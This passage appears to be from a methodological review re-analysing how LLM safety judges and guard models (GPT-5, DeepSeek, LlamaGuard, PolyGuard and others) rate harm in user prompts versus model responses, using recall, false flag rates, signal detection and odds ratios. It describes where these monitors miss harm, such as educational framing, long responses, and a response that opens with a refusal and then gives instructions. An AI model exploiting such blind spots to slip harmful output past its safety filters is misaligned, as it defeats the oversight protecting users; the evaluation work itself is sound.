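Accuracy, by contrast, was higher for responses than for prompts. GPT-5 matched the human label in 91.8% of decisions about prompts and 93.4% of those about responses, and DeepSeek did so in 88.7% and 96.2%. People rated 97% of the response decisions Safe, so a judge that always answered Safe would have been 97% accurate on responses, higher than either model.

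Macro F1 has the opposite weakness, because rare levels count as much as common ones. Neither judge gave the correct level to any of the seven High responses, so their F1 at that level is zero, and a quarter of the macro average depends on seven texts. Averaging only the other three levels gives GPT-5 about 0.73 on prompts and 0.47 on responses, and DeepSeek about 0.65 and 0.48. The gap between prompts and responses shrinks by more than a third for GPT-5 and by about two fifths for DeepSeek, though it remains large for both.

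Those three-level averages are new calculations from the paper's tables, as are the false flag rates, signal detection measures, matched comparisons and bounds that follow. The counts behind them were reconstructed from rounded figures, but they match the published totals where the paper gives any.

### How much of the gap is base rate

A filter depends mainly on whether the judge rates a text as harmful at any level above Safe. People rated the text harmful in 854 of the 5,000 decisions on prompts (17.1%), but in only 146 of the decisions on responses (2.9%). The rate falls similarly in the data from Mishra and colleagues, so the drop is not peculiar to Microsoft's corpus.

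On prompts, GPT-5 flagged 783 of the 854 harmful decisions and missed 71, a recall of 0.917. Its precision was 0.820, which implies about 955 flags in total, of which 172 were false. That is a false flag rate of 4.1% across the 4,146 safe decisions.

The paper's error analysis gives the counts for responses directly. GPT-5 missed 76 of the 146 harmful decisions and flagged the other 70, for a recall of 0.479. It also flagged 233 of the 4,854 safe decisions, or 4.8%. The DeepSeek figures in the table come from the same steps.

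| | Recall | False flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompts | 91.7% | 4.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5, responses | 47.9% | 4.8% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek, prompts | 86.3% | 5.3% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek, responses | 32.2% | 1.5% | 38.8% |

GPT-5's precision falls by almost 60 percentage points, mostly because the base rate is lower for responses. If the judge had kept its recall and false flag rate from prompts when it rated responses, it would have flagged about 134 of the 146 harmful decisions and 201 of the 4,854 safe ones. Its precision would have been 134 / 335, or 0.40, down from 0.82 on prompts. Lowering recall to the observed 0.479 reduces precision to 0.26, and the slightly higher false flag rate reduces it to the observed 0.23.

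DeepSeek's precision on responses was 0.39, higher than the 0.33 it would have reached at the responses' base rate with the error rates it had on prompts. The difference arose because it flagged far less content, both harmful and harmless. Comparing the judges by precision on responses would favor DeepSeek, even though it missed two thirds of the harmful content.

Severity might explain the fall in recall, though base rates cannot. Mild harm is easier to miss in both prompts and responses, and the harmful responses were milder than the harmful prompts. People rated 100 of the 146 harmful response decisions (68%) as Low severity, compared with 236 of the 854 harmful prompt decisions (28%).

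### Sensitivity and readiness to flag

Signal detection theory, which began as a way to describe how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, summarises recall and the false flag rate in two other numbers. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give the standard formulas, which for judges become:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false flag rate)

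c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false flag rate)]

The function z converts a proportion to the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion falls, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average harmful text and the average safe text on the judge's scale of evidence for harm. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of harm a text needs before the judge flags it, so a higher c means fewer flags.

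| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompts | 3.12 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5, responses | 1.61 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek, prompts | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek, responses | 1.70 | 1.31 |

Both judges were much less sensitive to harm in responses than in prompts, and c rose for both, but only DeepSeek needed more evidence before flagging a response. Measured from the average safe text, DeepSeek's cut-off rose from 1.61 for prompts to 2.16 for responses, while GPT-5's hardly changed (1.73 for prompts and 1.66 for responses). GPT-5's c still rose because the formula measures c from the midpoint between the safe and harmful averages, which moves closer to the safe average when the gap between the two shrinks.

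The change in d′ between text roles, 1.0 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for GPT-5, is several times larger than any change Gupta and Tanwisuth produced by varying the system prompt. They measured how well 13 models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones when deciding whether to refuse, which is a different task from judging. The largest significant difference in average d′ that they report between types of system prompt was 0.21, and the criterion moved by up to 0.25.

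These formulas assume that the judge's perceptions of safe and harmful texts are equally spread out, which is doubtful when "harmful" covers everything from Low to High. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version for unequal spread that uses s, the ratio of the safe spread to the harmful spread. One recall and one false flag rate are not enough to estimate s. If s were 0.7 in both roles, GPT-5's sensitivity would be 3.13 on prompts and 1.89 on responses, a somewhat smaller fall than with equal spread.

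A fall in d′ is also not yet evidence of DIF, because the harmful responses are milder than the harmful prompts.

### Prompts and responses with the same human label

The appendix reports recall at each severity level, so prompts and responses can be compared at the same severity. Recall at each level is the share of decisions in which the judge gave the same level as the annotators. Multiplying it by the number of texts in each category and adding up the four categories gives these counts.

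| Human label | GPT-5, prompts | GPT-5, responses | DeepSeek, prompts | DeepSeek, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 138 of 236 (58%) | 31 of 100 (31%) | 118 of 236 (50%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Medium | 198 of 274 (72%) | 19 of 39 (49%) | 165 of 274 (60%) | 8 of 39 (21%) |
| High | 281 of 344 (82%) | 0 of 7 | 227 of 344 (66%) | 0 of 7 |

Both judges agreed with people less often about responses at every level. For GPT-5, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio across the three levels, with agreements in place of flags, is:

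α = (138×69/336 + 198×20/313 + 281×7/351) / (98×31/336 + 76×19/313 + 63×0/351) = 46.6 / 13.7 ≈ 3.4

At equal labelled severity, the odds that GPT-5 agreed with the annotators were about 3.4 times as high for a prompt as for a response. The 95% interval is about 2.3 to 5.0, treating every decision as independent. DeepSeek's ratio is 4.2. Leaving out the High level, which has seven responses, lowers GPT-5's ratio to 3.0 and DeepSeek's to 3.8. Responses also contain relatively more sexual content and less hate than prompts, but matching on category as well as severity lowers GPT-5's ratio only to 3.2.

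Agreement does not measure strictness, because a judge could disagree with people by rating responses too high. The paper does not publish the full cross-tables showing how often each judge gave each wrong level, but for GPT-5 the totals limit how many Low texts it could have flagged.

GPT-5 failed to flag 71 harmful prompts. Even if all 71 were Low, it still flagged 165 of the 236 Low prompts, or 70%. It rated 31 of the 100 Low responses correctly. Any other Low response that it flagged must have been rated too high, and the error analysis counts only seven such ratings, so it flagged at most 38 Low responses. The same reasoning at the higher levels gives the following table.

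| Human label | Prompts GPT-5 flagged | Responses GPT-5 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Low | at least 69.9% | 31% to 38% |
| Medium or High | at least 88.5% | 69.6% to 84.8% |

At Low severity, the odds of a flag were at least 3.8 times as high for a prompt as for a response. Among safe texts, the odds were slightly lower for a prompt. If the human labels are right, GPT-5 has non-uniform DIF and distinguishes levels of harm less well in responses than in prompts, so a different cut-off for responses would not be enough to correct it.

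DeepSeek looks different, with odds of flagging a safe text that were 3.6 times as high for prompts as for responses. At Low severity it flagged at least 119 of 236 prompts and at most 39 of 100 responses, so the odds there were at least 1.6 times as high for prompts. These figures are compatible with uniform DIF, here a higher threshold for responses, but the bounds are too loose to rule out a loss of discrimination as well.

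Matching also shows that the milder harm in responses can explain at most 12 of the 44 percentage points by which GPT-5's recall fell. If GPT-5 had flagged responses at each severity level as often as prompts, its recall on responses would have been 79% in the least favourable case, where all 71 missed prompts were Low. It would have caught 70 of the 100 Low responses and all 46 of the others. The remaining drop of at least 31 points must come from something else that differs between prompts and responses with the same label.

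### False flags by category

GPT-5's overall false flag rate is almost the same in both roles, but the categories behind it are not.

| Category | Recall, prompts | Recall, responses | False flags, prompts | False flags, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 92% | 49% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Sexual | 90% | 41% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Violence | 90% | 64% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| Self-harm | 97% | 39% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

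Recall falls in all four categories. The false-flag rate rises eightfold for self-harm, from 5 of 1,144 safe decisions to 43 of 1,232, and fourfold for sexual content. It falls for violence and hate, but by so little that chance could explain the change.

The rubric could plausibly explain the self-harm figures. In describing the merged severity levels, Microsoft classes personal experiences of self-harm as Low even when the writer is seeking professional help. A model that answers a distressed user by naming the problem and recommending a helpline uses much the same vocabulary as those accounts. Prompts that people rated Safe for self-harm seldom mention the subject.

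The human labels may inflate the number of false flags on prompts. The 854 harmful prompts carry 854 harmful category labels, so each has only one. Microsoft's guide allows a text to belong to several categories, and a threat against an ethnic group could count as both hate and violence. If annotators wrote such a prompt for the hate category and recorded only that label, a judge that flagged both would get a false flag for violence. Correcting for this would lower GPT-5's false flag rate on prompts and make its rate on responses look worse by comparison.

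### Why the judge's errors distort measured change

These judges would give different estimates of how much models reduce harm. In the human labeling, the number of harmful category labels falls 83%, from 854 in prompts to 146 in responses. GPT-5's flags fall 68%, from about 955 to 303, and DeepSeek's fall 87%, from about 958 to 121.

GPT-5's labels make the models look worse than human labels do, even though GPT-5 is more lenient toward mildly harmful responses. Safe responses are so common that its 233 false flags outnumbered the 76 harmful decisions it missed. In a dataset with many mildly harmful responses, the misses would outnumber the false flags, and the same judge would exaggerate the improvement.

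This matters for a second evaluation in the same paper. Hu and colleagues took 600 public prompts: 450 from XSTest (a benchmark for excessive refusals) and 150 from Do-Not-Answer (a set of risky questions). Six models answered every prompt, and GPT-5 rated the harm in both the prompts and the responses. By its ratings, harm fell from prompt to response in 41% of pairs, stayed the same in 53% and rose in 6%. The researchers advise reading these results only for their direction, and note that GPT-5 rated some faithful historical or educational answers as violent.

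Comparisons between the six models are more reliable. GPT-5 rated 20.2% of responses from xAI's grok-4 as harmful, but only 8.0% of those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both figures are for responses to the same prompts, so any difference in how the judge treats prompts and responses does not affect the comparison. The judge could still wrongly flag one model's responses more often than another's because of their writing style.

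### What kinds of text caused the errors

GPT-5 made 329 errors on responses: 233 false flags, 76 misses and 20 cases where it detected harm but assigned the wrong level. Hu and colleagues used two language models to assign each error to one of seven patterns, based on the prompt, the response, the labels and the judge's stated reasons. The two models agreed on 81% of cases, and a third model decided the rest.

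Educational or explanatory framing was the most common error pattern, with 155 errors (47.1%). It includes medical, historical, fictional and analytical text, and text that condemns the harm it describes. This pattern accounted for 63 of the 76 misses and 89 of the 233 false flags. Another 143 errors (43.5%) were false flags on safe text that contained harm-related words, such as crisis support or a refusal that named what the user had asked for.

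These results only partly fit the explanation in the body of the paper. Hu and colleagues suggest there that long, safety-minded responses dilute the harmful passage, and that judges rate the whole text Safe because of its good intention. The coders did not choose dilution as the main pattern for any of the 329 errors, and they chose the assumption that a cautious response must be safe for only five. Length may still have contributed, since each error could have only one main pattern, and the researchers note that errors tended to occur in longer responses.

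The rubric is unclear about how to rate educational text. Microsoft classes violence-related terms in educational, historical or medical contexts as Safe, but rates historical references to genocide as Medium even when the writer does not endorse it. An explanation of the thumbscrew could be defended as either Safe or Medium. Prompts in this corpus rarely raise the problem because their harmful language is usually direct, in the form of threats, slurs or explicit descriptions. Models often write explanations, and much of the harmful content in their responses has an educational purpose.

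In that case, much of the difference would come from genre rather than role. A judge that misread educational text at the same rate in prompts and responses would still do worse on responses, because responses contain more of it. Testing this would require coding GPT-5's errors on prompts the same way. It made about 409 of those, more than on responses, and nobody has published an analysis of them.

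### Other differences between the prompts and the responses

Prompts and responses overlap little in length. The median prompt is 21 tokens and the median response is 221. No prompt exceeds 500 characters, while 79.5% of responses do. Only about 256 responses are short enough to compare with any prompt, and few of those are likely to be harmful.

There is some evidence that length alone can reduce recall. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random and asked three small models to list the harmful ones. Recall fell as the text grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and it was lower in long texts than when the models read each sentence alone. But most of Microsoft's responses are shorter than the shortest text in that experiment, and the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the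 effect for GPT-5 is unknown.

The prompts may also be unusually easy to judge. Annotators wrote them to match definitions that the judges later received as a rubric, while the responses were not written to match any definitions. Many of the examples in Microsoft's guide read like posts by ordinary users. One of them, a first-person statement about an interest in bondage, is nearly identical to a corpus prompt printed in Hu and colleagues' appendix. A judge whose instructions contain almost the exact text and its severity level can rate the prompt largely by matching it to the example. It is unclear how many other prompts resemble the examples this closely.

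The annotators and the judges also had different instructions. The annotators' internal guidelines contained fuller definitions and more examples than the public rubric. If those guidelines explain how to treat educational answers, for example, the judges lacked information that mattered mainly for responses. The annotators must also have read each prompt to score relevance, but Hu and colleagues do not state whether the judges were given the prompt when rating a response. This matters because a reply such as "yes, that would work" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

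### How far the human labels can be trusted

Every matched comparison above treats the human label as the measure of harm. Mistakes in those labels affect results for prompts and responses very differently because harmful responses are rare. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of safe decisions as harmful, they would add about 41 mistaken labels among prompts, equal to 5% of the 854 harmful labels. They would add about 49 among responses, equal to a third of the 146 harmful labels. The judge's measured recall would then fall when it correctly classified the mislabeled text as safe.

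Label errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap between GPT-5's recall on prompts and on responses. If GPT-5 flagged harmful responses as often as harmful prompts, half of the responses labeled harmful would have to be mislabeled to bring its measured recall down to 48%. After allowing for the milder harm in responses, about four in ten would still have to be mislabeled.

Subtler errors are harder to dismiss. In the earlier invented example, label error alone produced an odds ratio of about 2.5 for an invariant judge with a discrimination of 1.5. With a discrimination of 2, the ratio would have been 3.3, close to the 3.4 for GPT-5's agreement with annotators. The example assumed fairly noisy labels. Careful adjudication should have made Microsoft's labels better, at least for the 571 conversations that two people labelled, but the paper gives no agreement statistic to confirm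 this.

Agreement on responses varies across other studies. The two annotators who checked labels for Mishra and colleagues had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), another Microsoft project, covers harms to disabled people. Its pairs of annotators averaged only 0.31 when judging whether responses were harmful. Its four annotators had a higher figure for how harmful the prompts were (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.632), but the two figures are not directly comparable because they rated prompts on a five-point scale.

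Annotators may also apply the scale differently to prompts and responses because harm is much rarer in responses. In Microsoft's corpus, 68% of prompts and 11% of responses were harmful. Research on visual search has long found that people change their standards when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of these experiments, found that people's standards shifted more when the difference in how common targets were was larger.

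People usually give fewer positive answers when targets are rare. But *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells in blood samples, notes that rarity can also make people readier to say yes. If Microsoft's annotators set a higher bar for harm in responses than in prompts, the responses they labelled Low would be more harmful than the Low prompts, and GPT-5 would be more lenient than it seems. If they set a lower bar, that would explain part of GPT-5's apparent leniency.

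The study's 10,000 decisions carry less information than 10,000 independent decisions would, because each text contributes four decisions and each response belongs to the same conversation as a prompt. The matched comparison is less affected, since every harmful prompt has one harmful label and few responses have more than one. Its main weakness is small numbers, with only 39 Medium and 7 High response decisions. Both judges are 2025 models, and it is unknown how newer models would do on the same texts.

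One conversation in the corpus avoids most of these problems by accident. The prompt describes armour-piercing ammunition tearing through a test vehicle, and instead of answering, gpt-5.1 repeated the sentence with one extra comma. The prompt and response therefore match in length, genre, vocabulary and severity, and annotators rated both Low for violence. Hu and colleagues do not report how the judges rated them.

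## Guard models judging responses with and without the prompt: the Southeast Asian benchmark

Hu and colleagues did not specify whether their judges saw the prompt when rating a response. *SEA-SafeguardBench* tests how much seeing the prompt matters for one guard model. It also reports prompt and response scores for far more judges than the two in Microsoft's study.

### What the benchmark contains

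The benchmark covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses. The researchers hired 50 students who speak the regional languages to write, label or correct the texts.

The general subset consists of 600 conversations from three existing English safety datasets. Google's translation system translated them, and annotators edited every translation. The "in-the-wild" subset has only prompts. Annotators wrote them in pairs, one safe and one harmful, on a local subject such as a festival. The content generation subset is about local taboos. One prompt is a request for a newsletter telling people in Myanmar that they may touch Buddhist monks without permission. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the responses, the researchers dropped any refusals, and four annotators labelled each remaining prompt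 and response.

The researchers tested nine general models acting as judges, eleven trained guard models and four commercial moderation services. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Lowering a judge's cut-off for flagging raises recall but usually reduces precision, and AUPRC is the average precision across all levels of recall, given here out of 100.

Comparing AUPRC between prompts and responses requires knowing the share of harmful examples in each, because a judge that guesses at random scores roughly that share. Mishra and colleagues gave WildGuard only the prompts and scored it on how well it predicted which responses were harmful. Its AUPRC was 4.1 in a test set where 3.6% of responses were harmful, so it did little better than guessing.

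Second, AUPRC depends only on how a judge ranks texts within one role. If a guard lowered its score for every response by the same amount, the ranking and the AUPRC would stay the same, so AUPRC cannot reveal uniform DIF.

### Comparing roles within one subset

On the general subset in English, GPT-4o scores 94.9 on prompts and 90.4 on responses. Of the 20 systems scored on both, 19 do worse on responses. Translation into the regional languages lowers the average score by 5.7 points for prompts and responses alike, so the gap changes little.

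But 349 of the 600 prompts are harmful, compared with 251 of the 600 responses. If GPT-4o separated harmful from safe responses as well as it does prompts, the lower base rate alone would reduce its AUPRC to between 90.6 and 92.9. The base rate therefore explains at least 2.0 and perhaps 4.3 points of the 4.5-point gap. This estimate and the recall figures, odds ratios and sensitivities that follow are new calculations from the published tables.

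The appendix gives F1 and false flag rates for most judges, which is enough to calculate recall. The table shows three of these judges on the general subset in English: PolyGuard-Ministral 8B (a multilingual guard), Google's general model Gemma 3 27B, and LlamaGuard-3 8B, a later version of the guard from Inan and colleagues.

| | Recall, prompts | Recall, responses | False flags, prompts | False flags, responses | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
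|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 92% | 92% | 33% | 34% | 85.1 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 95% | 44% | 46% | 84.6 | 73.5 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 79% | 73% | 12% | 7% | 84.1 | 79.5 |

PolyGuard's F1 falls by eight points from prompts to responses, even though its error rates are almost identical for both. LlamaGuard's F1 falls the least, but it is the only one of the three models whose error rates clearly differ. Its sensitivity (d′) is about 2.0 for both prompts and responses, so it distinguishes harmful from safe text equally well in each. Its criterion (c) rises from 0.2 for prompts to 0.4 for responses, which means its threshold for flagging responses is higher. Its AUPRC scores of 93.9 and 92.1 do not reflect this difference in threshold.

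These error rates also depend on the cut-off. Developers usually have a guard flag a text when it assigns "unsafe" a probability above 0.5, which *SEA-SafeguardBench* argues is often a poor choice. F1 peaked at a cut-off of around 0.1 for LlamaGuard-3 8B and Google's ShieldGemma 9B, while Gemma 3 27B's results hardly changed with the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, LlamaGuard-3 and ShieldGemma could therefore catch some of the harm they miss, and the best cut-off may differ between prompts and responses.

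On the content generation subset in English, by contrast, 16 of the 20 systems score higher on responses than on prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B, for example, scores 55.0 on prompts and 72.6 on responses.

Averages over all subsets hide this reversal because the prompt average includes the in-the-wild subset, which most judges find easy and which has no responses. GPT-4o averages 84.9 on prompts and 76.2 on responses, but excluding the in-the-wild prompts lowers its prompt average to 78.0 and shrinks the gap from 8.7 points to 1.8. According to the paper's appendix, all models perform substantially worse on responses, but even with the in-the-wild prompts included, Qwen3Guard averages higher on responses (81.6) than on prompts (79.5).

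*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, has the same problem. It reports that ShieldGemma 9B scores 75.1 on prompts and 55.2 on responses, a gap of 19.9 points, but the prompt score again includes the in-the-wild subset. On content generation alone, ShieldGemma averages 54.0 on prompts and 55.2 on responses, so the gap disappears. The team's own best guard, SEA-Guard-12B, scores higher on general prompts (95.9) than on general responses (90.8), but lower on content generation prompts (59.7) than on content generation responses (75.4). Qwen3Guard shows the same reversal in English.

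### How the scoring rule treats "sensitive" texts

The reversal comes partly from a scoring rule. Annotators could label content generation texts safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" covered texts that might upset some people without being harmful, as well as texts on which no majority agreed. Most guards output only "safe" or "harmful", so the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. They reasoned that a system can still respond carefully to a sensitive prompt, but a sensitive response may already contain something risky.

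That is a defensible policy for a filter, but it makes the reference labels treat prompts and responses differently. In about a quarter of the content generation conversations, annotators labelled both the prompt and the response sensitive. The rule turns each of these into a safe prompt with a harmful response. A judge that rates both texts the same, as the annotators did, is therefore marked wrong on one of them.

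The rule also changes the base rates. Under it, about 22% of the prompts and 39% of the responses count as harmful. Leaving out sensitive texts changes those figures to 47% and 9%. LlamaGuard-3 8B's score then rises from 56.7 to 89.9 on prompts and falls from 67.1 to 57.6 on responses. All 18 systems with published results for the version without sensitive texts do worse on responses than on prompts. Nearly every judge scores higher on whichever role has the higher base rate, so neither version shows which role the judges handle better.

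The researchers give little weight to the version without sensitive texts because ambiguous cases are the main difficulty in cultural safety. Still, with both versions, one can calculate how often a judge flagged texts with each of the three human labels. The table covers the English texts: 382 safe, 788 sensitive and 335 harmful prompts, and 923 safe, 492 sensitive and 90 harmful responses.

| Human label | LlamaGuard-3 8B, prompts / responses | Gemma 3 27B, prompts / responses | PolyGuard-Ministral 8B, prompts / responses |
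|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2% / 2% | 20% / 11% | 24% / 7% |
| Sensitive | 15% / 8% | 57% / 41% | 62% / 28% |
| Harmful | 50% / 36% | 88% / 70% | 82% / 62% |
| Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Among texts with the same human label, all three judges flag prompts more often than responses, except that LlamaGuard rarely flags safe texts of either kind. This pattern looks more like a higher threshold for flagging responses than a reduced ability to tell harmful responses from safe ones.

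Errors in the human labels could produce some of it. If the labels are as noisy as in the earlier invented example, an invariant judge would have an odds ratio of about 2, given the smaller difference in harm between these prompts and responses. That is enough to explain the results for LlamaGuard and Gemma, but not for PolyGuard. The labels are probably noisier for responses than for prompts, because the annotators agreed less often about responses.

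PolyGuard is also the judge with almost identical error rates in both roles on the general subset, so its leniency toward responses depends on the content. One reason may be the wording of the prompts, which the researchers generated from templates that openly ask for an article or a campaign promoting a taboo act. The responses are the articles themselves, and a guard with little knowledge of the taboo might detect the harm in them less easily than in the requests.

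### Hiding the prompt from the guard

The researchers tested how context affects LlamaGuard-3 8B. The guard first classified each prompt, then classified the response twice, once with the prompt visible and once without it.

When the prompt was harmful and the response safe, the guard flagged the prompt and wrongly flagged the response in 4% of conversations if it saw the prompt while judging the response, and in 1% if it didn't. When both were harmful, it flagged the prompt but missed the response in 16% of conversations with the prompt visible and in 26% without it. Seeing a safe prompt made little difference to how it rated the response. *SEA-SafeguardBench* describes the effect of harmful prompts as shortcut reasoning, in which the guard flags a response because of what the user asked.

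Alternatively, a harmful prompt may lower the threshold for flagging any response that follows. LlamaGuard classified the prompts identically in both conditions, so the conversations whose prompts it flagged are the same in each. In those conversations, it flagged about 77% of the harmful responses and 7% of the safe ones when it could see the prompt, and about 63% and 2% when it could not. Its d′, a measure of how well it separates harmful from safe responses, was about 2.2 with the prompt and 2.5 without it, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the published percentages. Seeing the prompt made the guard more likely to flag both kinds of response but no better at telling them apart.

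Whether hiding the prompt helps depends on the share of responses that are safe. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, about 93% of responses to malicious prompts were safe. For every 1,000 such responses, changes in error rates of the size found here would avoid about 28 false flags and add 7 misses. The general subset has 100 safe and 249 harmful responses to harmful prompts, so the same changes there would avoid 3 false flags and add 25 misses.

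In the experiment, LlamaGuard misclassified over 99% of the conversations that paired a safe prompt with a harmful response, often by rating both texts safe. The researchers conclude that it underestimates the danger of harmful responses to seemingly benign prompts.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The general subset has only two conversations that pair a safe prompt with a harmful response, each in eight languages, for a total of 16. The scoring rule adds another 850 from the content generation subset, but annotators had labelled both the prompt and the response sensitive in 830 of them. The paper does not state which subsets the experiment combined. If it used both, about 96% of the supposed failures on harmful responses to safe prompts involve a prompt and response that annotators had given the same label. LlamaGuard was counted as correct only if it called the prompt safe and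 the response harmful. Gemma 3 27B erred in the other direction in the same experiment, tending to flag too much.

In the general subset, the human label for the prompt matches the human label for the response 83% of the time. A filter that copied the human prompt labels without reading the responses would have an F1 of 83.0 on responses. The best published F1 on the English responses is 80.0, from Llama 3.1 70B. A high response score on this subset is therefore poor evidence that a judge assessed the response.

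### When the prompt is legitimate context

Some short replies cannot be rated without the prompt. A policy may also define harm in terms of the prompt, as Mishra and colleagues do when they ask whether a response complies with a malicious intent.

A prompt can also make a classifier more likely to flag a response without changing what the response means. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts together with responses, then withheld the responses at test time. Four of them still had an AUPRC of 38 to 51, compared with 65 to 71 with the responses included. They had evidently learned which prompts tend to lead to harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 scored 5.2 without the response and 88.5 with it, so almost all of its performance depended on the response.

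For a filter, a harmful prompt is useful evidence that the response may also be harmful. But that evidence distorts the comparison when someone wants to know whether the response is less harmful than the prompt. A harmful prompt raises the rating of a safe response, so the model appears to have reduced harm by less than it did.

Researchers could tell the two apart by having people label the same responses with and without the prompts. If the prompt changes the human label, it is part of the response's meaning. If only the judge's rating rises, the prompt has contaminated the rating. *SEA-SafeguardBench* argues that harm in its responses is usually evident from the text alone. The content generation labels cannot confirm this, because annotators labelled prompts and responses in pairs.

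Guard developers also build their systems to use different context for prompts and responses. Tasawong and colleagues had language models label each SEA-Guard training prompt by itself but each response together with its prompt. In *GLiGuard*, a predicted refusal changes the verdict on a response to "safe", regardless of the safety classifier's output. Annotators for the Southeast Asian benchmark were likewise instructed to label every refusal safe.

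This rule could prevent guards from wrongly flagging refusals that name what the user asked for, an error GPT-5 made in Microsoft's study. It would also let through a response that opens with a refusal and then gives the instructions, if the guard classified it as a refusal. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the guard of that name, treats refusal and response harm as separate questions. It gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). A refusal and a helpful answer are both harmless, so a harm rating cannot show whether the model refused.

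### Trained guards with small average gaps

Some recent guards appear to judge responses almost as well as prompts. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, present CoLaGuard, which reasons through a fixed number of internal steps instead of writing out its reasoning. The 8B version has an average F1 of 84.2 on prompts and 83.3 on responses.

Each average covers five test sets, and most of the sets used for prompts differ from those used for responses. Weighting the test sets by size reverses the gap, giving 79.8 on prompts and 81.6 on responses. The choice of test sets matters as much for other guards. *GLiGuard* reports averages of 88.7 on prompts and 84.1 on responses for Qwen3Guard, and 89.4 and 69.3 for a version of PolyGuard.

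HarmBench, a collection for testing resistance to attacks, is included in both of CoLaGuard's averages, but it supplies 239 prompts and 602 responses, so its two scores come from quite different samples. WildGuardTest is the closest to a shared test set, with 1,756 prompts and 1,768 responses. On WildGuardTest, CoLaGuard's F1 is 89.4 on prompts and 81.2 on responses. GuardReasoner 8B, a guard that writes out its reasoning and was trained on the same data, has a larger gap (89.2 and 78.2). Llama Guard 3 scores slightly higher on responses (70.8) than on prompts (68.5).

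CoLaGuard's eight-point F1 gap on WildGuardTest is about as large as PolyGuard-Ministral's on the general subset, where PolyGuard-Ministral's error rates barely differed between prompts and responses. Sai and colleagues don't report recall or false flag rates, so it is unclear whether CoLaGuard's gap comes from how it judges responses or from the mix of harmful and safe texts.

Llama Guard 3's reversal is harder to attribute to the mix alone, because the other two guards were tested on the same texts and did worse on responses. At least some of these guards must therefore differ in how they treat prompts and responses, although F1 cannot show which one treats them most equally.

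CoLaGuard reads the prompt and the response together before it labels either one, so its prompt scores may partly reflect how the model answered. A filter that screens prompts before the model answers would not have that information.

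## The same text attributed to a different speaker

In Microsoft's corpus and the Southeast Asian benchmark, the prompts and responses are different texts, so any comparison between them depends on human labels that may be wrong. Showing a judge the same text twice, attributed to a different speaker each time, requires neither human labels nor an anchor judge, as long as the text's harm does not depend on who is speaking.

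No published study appears to have presented the same text once as a user's prompt and once as a model's response. Several have changed a text's stated author or narrator, and their results give some idea of how large the effect of changing the speaker can be.

### Naming a different author

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models for the right position on 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each wrote 50 statements per topic, 4,800 in all. Every model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings.

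The conditions differed only in a phrase naming the text's author. The blind condition omitted the phrase, and the others attributed the text to an unspecified language model, one of the four models, "a person", or a person from China, France or the United States.

In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every rater, whichever model had written the statements. The table gives the change from that condition in percentage points.

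| Rater | Attributed to a language model, all topics | Attributed to a person from China, international politics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| Mistral Large | −0.85 | −4.51 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

Comparing human and machine authors comes closest to comparing prompts and responses, and the difference was tiny. o3-mini's agreement rose by 0.60 points when the text was attributed to a language model and by 0.67 when it was attributed to "a person". But the models agreed with almost every statement, so an average over all topics is weak evidence about borderline ones. A harm judge's average could hide a shift in the same way if most of its texts were plainly safe or plainly harmful.

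Some individual ratings changed drastically. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale argue that the models rate a statement from the viewpoint they expect its author to hold. If so, the attribution changed the question the models were answering, much as the basketball item means something different to men and women. A harm judge might likewise assess intent when text is labeled "user" and consequences when it is labeled "assistant", even if its instructions are the same for both.

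The study has two weaknesses that a test of safety judges should avoid. Each model rated each statement only once per condition, so a large change on a single statement could be partly random. The significance tests also treated the conditions as unrelated samples, although they contained the same statements, and so lost much of the precision that comes from comparing identical texts.

### Making one speaker the narrator

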